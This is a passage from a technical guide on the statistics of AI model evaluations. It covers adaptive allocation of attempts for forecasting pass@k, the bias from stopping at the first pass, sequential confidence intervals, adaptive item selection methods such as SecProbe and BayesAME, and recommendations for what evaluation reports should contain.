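So far, every item has received the same number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues instead choose the next item using the results so far, in order to forecast pass@k at large k. They repeat these steps until the budget runs out:

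1. Find the lowest number of passes on any item.
2. Among the items with that number of passes, find those with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of these at random, make one attempt and update its counts.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten items on any attempt and never passes another ten. Dividing 200 attempts equally gives each item ten. Under the rule, an item drops out as soon as it has a pass, so the easy items use only about 20 attempts in total. The other ten items get about 18 attempts each, which lowers the highest p compatible with their failures from 0.26 to 0.15.

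If even one item is broken, the rule wastes all the remaining attempts on it once every other item has a pass. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every p is strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes this case. In practice, an evaluator could set a maximum number of attempts per item and check any item that reaches it.

To justify concentrating on hard items, they analyse the plug-in estimate of pass@k, which is 1 minus the average of (1 − c/n)^k. With many attempts, the variance of one item's term is about k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n. For a fixed total, the sum of these variances is smallest when each item's share of the attempts is proportional to

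√(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

Here is how the formula would divide attempts among four items.

| Item's p | Share for pass@1 | Share for pass@10 | Share for pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 49% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 38% | 56% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 13% | 44% |

The largest share of attempts goes to items with p near 1/(2k). For pass@1, these are items the model passes half the time, so sending attempts to the hardest items would estimate it poorly. Even for pass@100, an item with p = 0.00001 should get less than a tenth as many attempts as one with p = 0.01, since it will probably remain unsolved, but the rule gives it more. The formula requires the evaluator to know p in advance, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for their beta-binomial forecasts.

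Their evidence for the rule comes mainly from simulations, because they found its benefit hard to isolate on real data. In the simulation of 64 items described earlier, the rule reduced the typical error in the beta-binomial forecast of pass@1000 from 0.41 to 0.24 percentage points, although the intervals around these results overlap. It reduced the error of the older binned method from 17 points to 5. The rule helped most when a few items were much harder than the rest. When most items are hard, it spreads attempts almost evenly, so it helps little.

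### Stopping at the first pass

Rerunning an item only until it passes saves attempts but, as in the earlier example, makes c/n too high on average. The first pass comes on attempt n with probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1), and the evaluator then records 1/n. Averaging over all n gives

expected value of c/n = −p·log(p)/(1 − p).

This average is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.26 when p is 0.1 and 0.047 when p is 0.01. The relative error is worst for hard items. At p = 0.01, the average is almost five times p. Limiting each item to ten attempts barely helps, since the average at p = 0.1 is still 0.24.

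The evaluator can solve this problem by waiting for a second pass and recording 1/(n − 1) instead of 2/n, where n is the attempt on which the second pass comes. That attempt is n with probability (n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n − 2), so the factors of n − 1 cancel and the average is exactly p. This method requires more attempts on hard items, and it never stops on an item that the model never passes.

The likelihood needs no such correction. If the evaluator stops at the first pass and it comes on the fourth attempt, the probability of the record is p(1 − p)³. If the evaluator had planned four attempts and seen one pass, it would be 4p(1 − p)³. The factor of 4 does not depend on p, so both records give the same evidence about p. A beta-binomial fit to many items can therefore use the counts whichever stopping rule produced them. The maximum likelihood estimate for a single item is still 1/4, and it is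 still biased when attempts stop at the first pass.

Kazdan and colleagues use this argument to justify fitting their statistical model after choosing items adaptively. The argument holds because their rule for choosing items depends only on earlier passes and failures, all of which are included in the fit. It would fail if an evaluator read the transcripts and gave extra attempts to items the AI seemed close to solving, because the transcripts contain evidence about p that the counts leave out. It would also fail if the evaluator discarded some results or let the AI learn from earlier attempts.

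If an evaluator checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it excludes a particular value, the evaluator will exclude a correct value about 19% of the time, rather than 5%. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct intervals that can be checked continuously. They keep a running score for each possible pass rate, of the same kind that Li, Hays and colleagues use, and rule out any pass rate whose score reaches 20. The evaluator can then stop at any time and still have 95% confidence.

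### Choosing the next item

Adaptive tests such as the GMAT, an admissions exam for business schools, use an item response model to choose each question based on a candidate's earlier answers. If all items have equal discrimination, an attempt gives information about ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. An item that an AI model passes half the time is about five times as informative as one it passes 5% of the time. Because the test keeps choosing items with difficulty near the AI model's estimated ability, strong and weak models may both pass about half of their attempts. Their raw pass rates are then a poor guide to ability, and any comparison depends on the estimated difficulties.

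*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents that have to find and repair security flaws, and creates a new task when no suitable one exists. Starting from 150 tasks, it needed 244 to reach a target level of information about the agents, compared with 328 when it created tasks at random and 346 when it created them all in one batch. The largest saving, 29.5%, is less impressive than it sounds, because the adaptive method chose its tasks to improve the same measure that defined the target.

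A test on new agents is more convincing. Luo and colleagues calibrated the tasks using six language models, each in two scaffolds, and then tested three other models in the same scaffolds. They compared each ability estimate with the estimate from all 353 tasks.

| Choice of tasks | Tasks needed for an error of 0.15 | Typical error after 100 tasks | Typical error after 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
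| Adaptive | 140 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Random | 181 | 0.240 | 0.140 |
| Fixed order | 194 | 0.260 | 0.145 |

Adaptive choice saved 41 tasks per agent compared with random choice. But if each of the 12 calibration agents attempted every task once, calibration took about 4,200 runs. Those runs also measured the 12 agents, but even so, a laboratory testing only a few new agents would probably not save as many runs as calibration used. The reference estimates use the same difficulties as the adaptive ones, so comparing the two would not reveal an error in the calibration.

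*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from a subset of its items. It uses earlier models' results, and assumes that if those models did similarly on two items, the new model will too. The method picks the next item that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the total score. It stops when the estimate has stabilized and its 95% interval is narrower than a limit set by the user.

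In tests on seven benchmarks, the method was more accurate than competing methods in nearly all cases, including when the new models were much better than the earlier ones. It needs earlier results that distinguish the items, and without them it falls back on choosing items at random. This happened with pass/fail scores on three of the benchmarks, even when the method had results from half of the available earlier models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues got better results using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, but evaluators of agents rarely have that probability.

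Their interval shrinks to zero after the model has answered every item once, so it covers only the score on that one run. An evaluator who wants pass@1 would have to add the error from how much the score would change on another run.

Hsu and Shekhar are more doubtful about adaptive choice. They also used predictions based on earlier models, but found that choosing items at random was often as good as choosing them adaptively on synthetic data, and sometimes better. Their intervals remain valid even if the predictions are wrong. The drawback of this protection is that a method that rarely picks some items has to allow for unexpected results on them. They describe the work as preliminary. Random choice is the safer default for a new kind of model, and adaptive choice makes more sense when an evaluator tests many similar models on one well-calibrated set of items.

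### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. For pass counts, a report should let readers refit the models and change the assumptions. It should contain:

- **The number of passes c and attempts n for every model and item.** These should include items with no passes and items that the evaluator later removed, with the reason. Readers can calculate pass@k, fit a beta-binomial or item response model, and compare two models item by item. An average pass rate allows none of this.
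- **The stopping rule.** This covers how the evaluator chose n, whether results affected the choice of the next item, and any limit on attempts. If someone made decisions by reading transcripts, the report should mention it, because the counts alone no longer give a valid likelihood.
- **The elicitation condition.** Readers need the prompt, tools, scaffold, decoding settings and budget for each attempt, and the separate results if any of these varied. They also need to know which settings the evaluator chose after seeing scores on the same items.
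- **The quantity that the evaluator wanted to estimate.** "Capability" is too vague. Pass@1 on these 50 items, pass@100 on similar items and the share of solvable items are different quantities, and the same counts may be enough for one and not for another.
- **Intervals that state whether the items are fixed or sampled.** Miller also recommends reporting the number of items, the number of groups they came in, and the standard error of the difference when comparing models.

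For the 50 items with ten attempts each, a clear way to report the result would be "pass@1 = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.016 for these items and 0.039 for new items from the same source".
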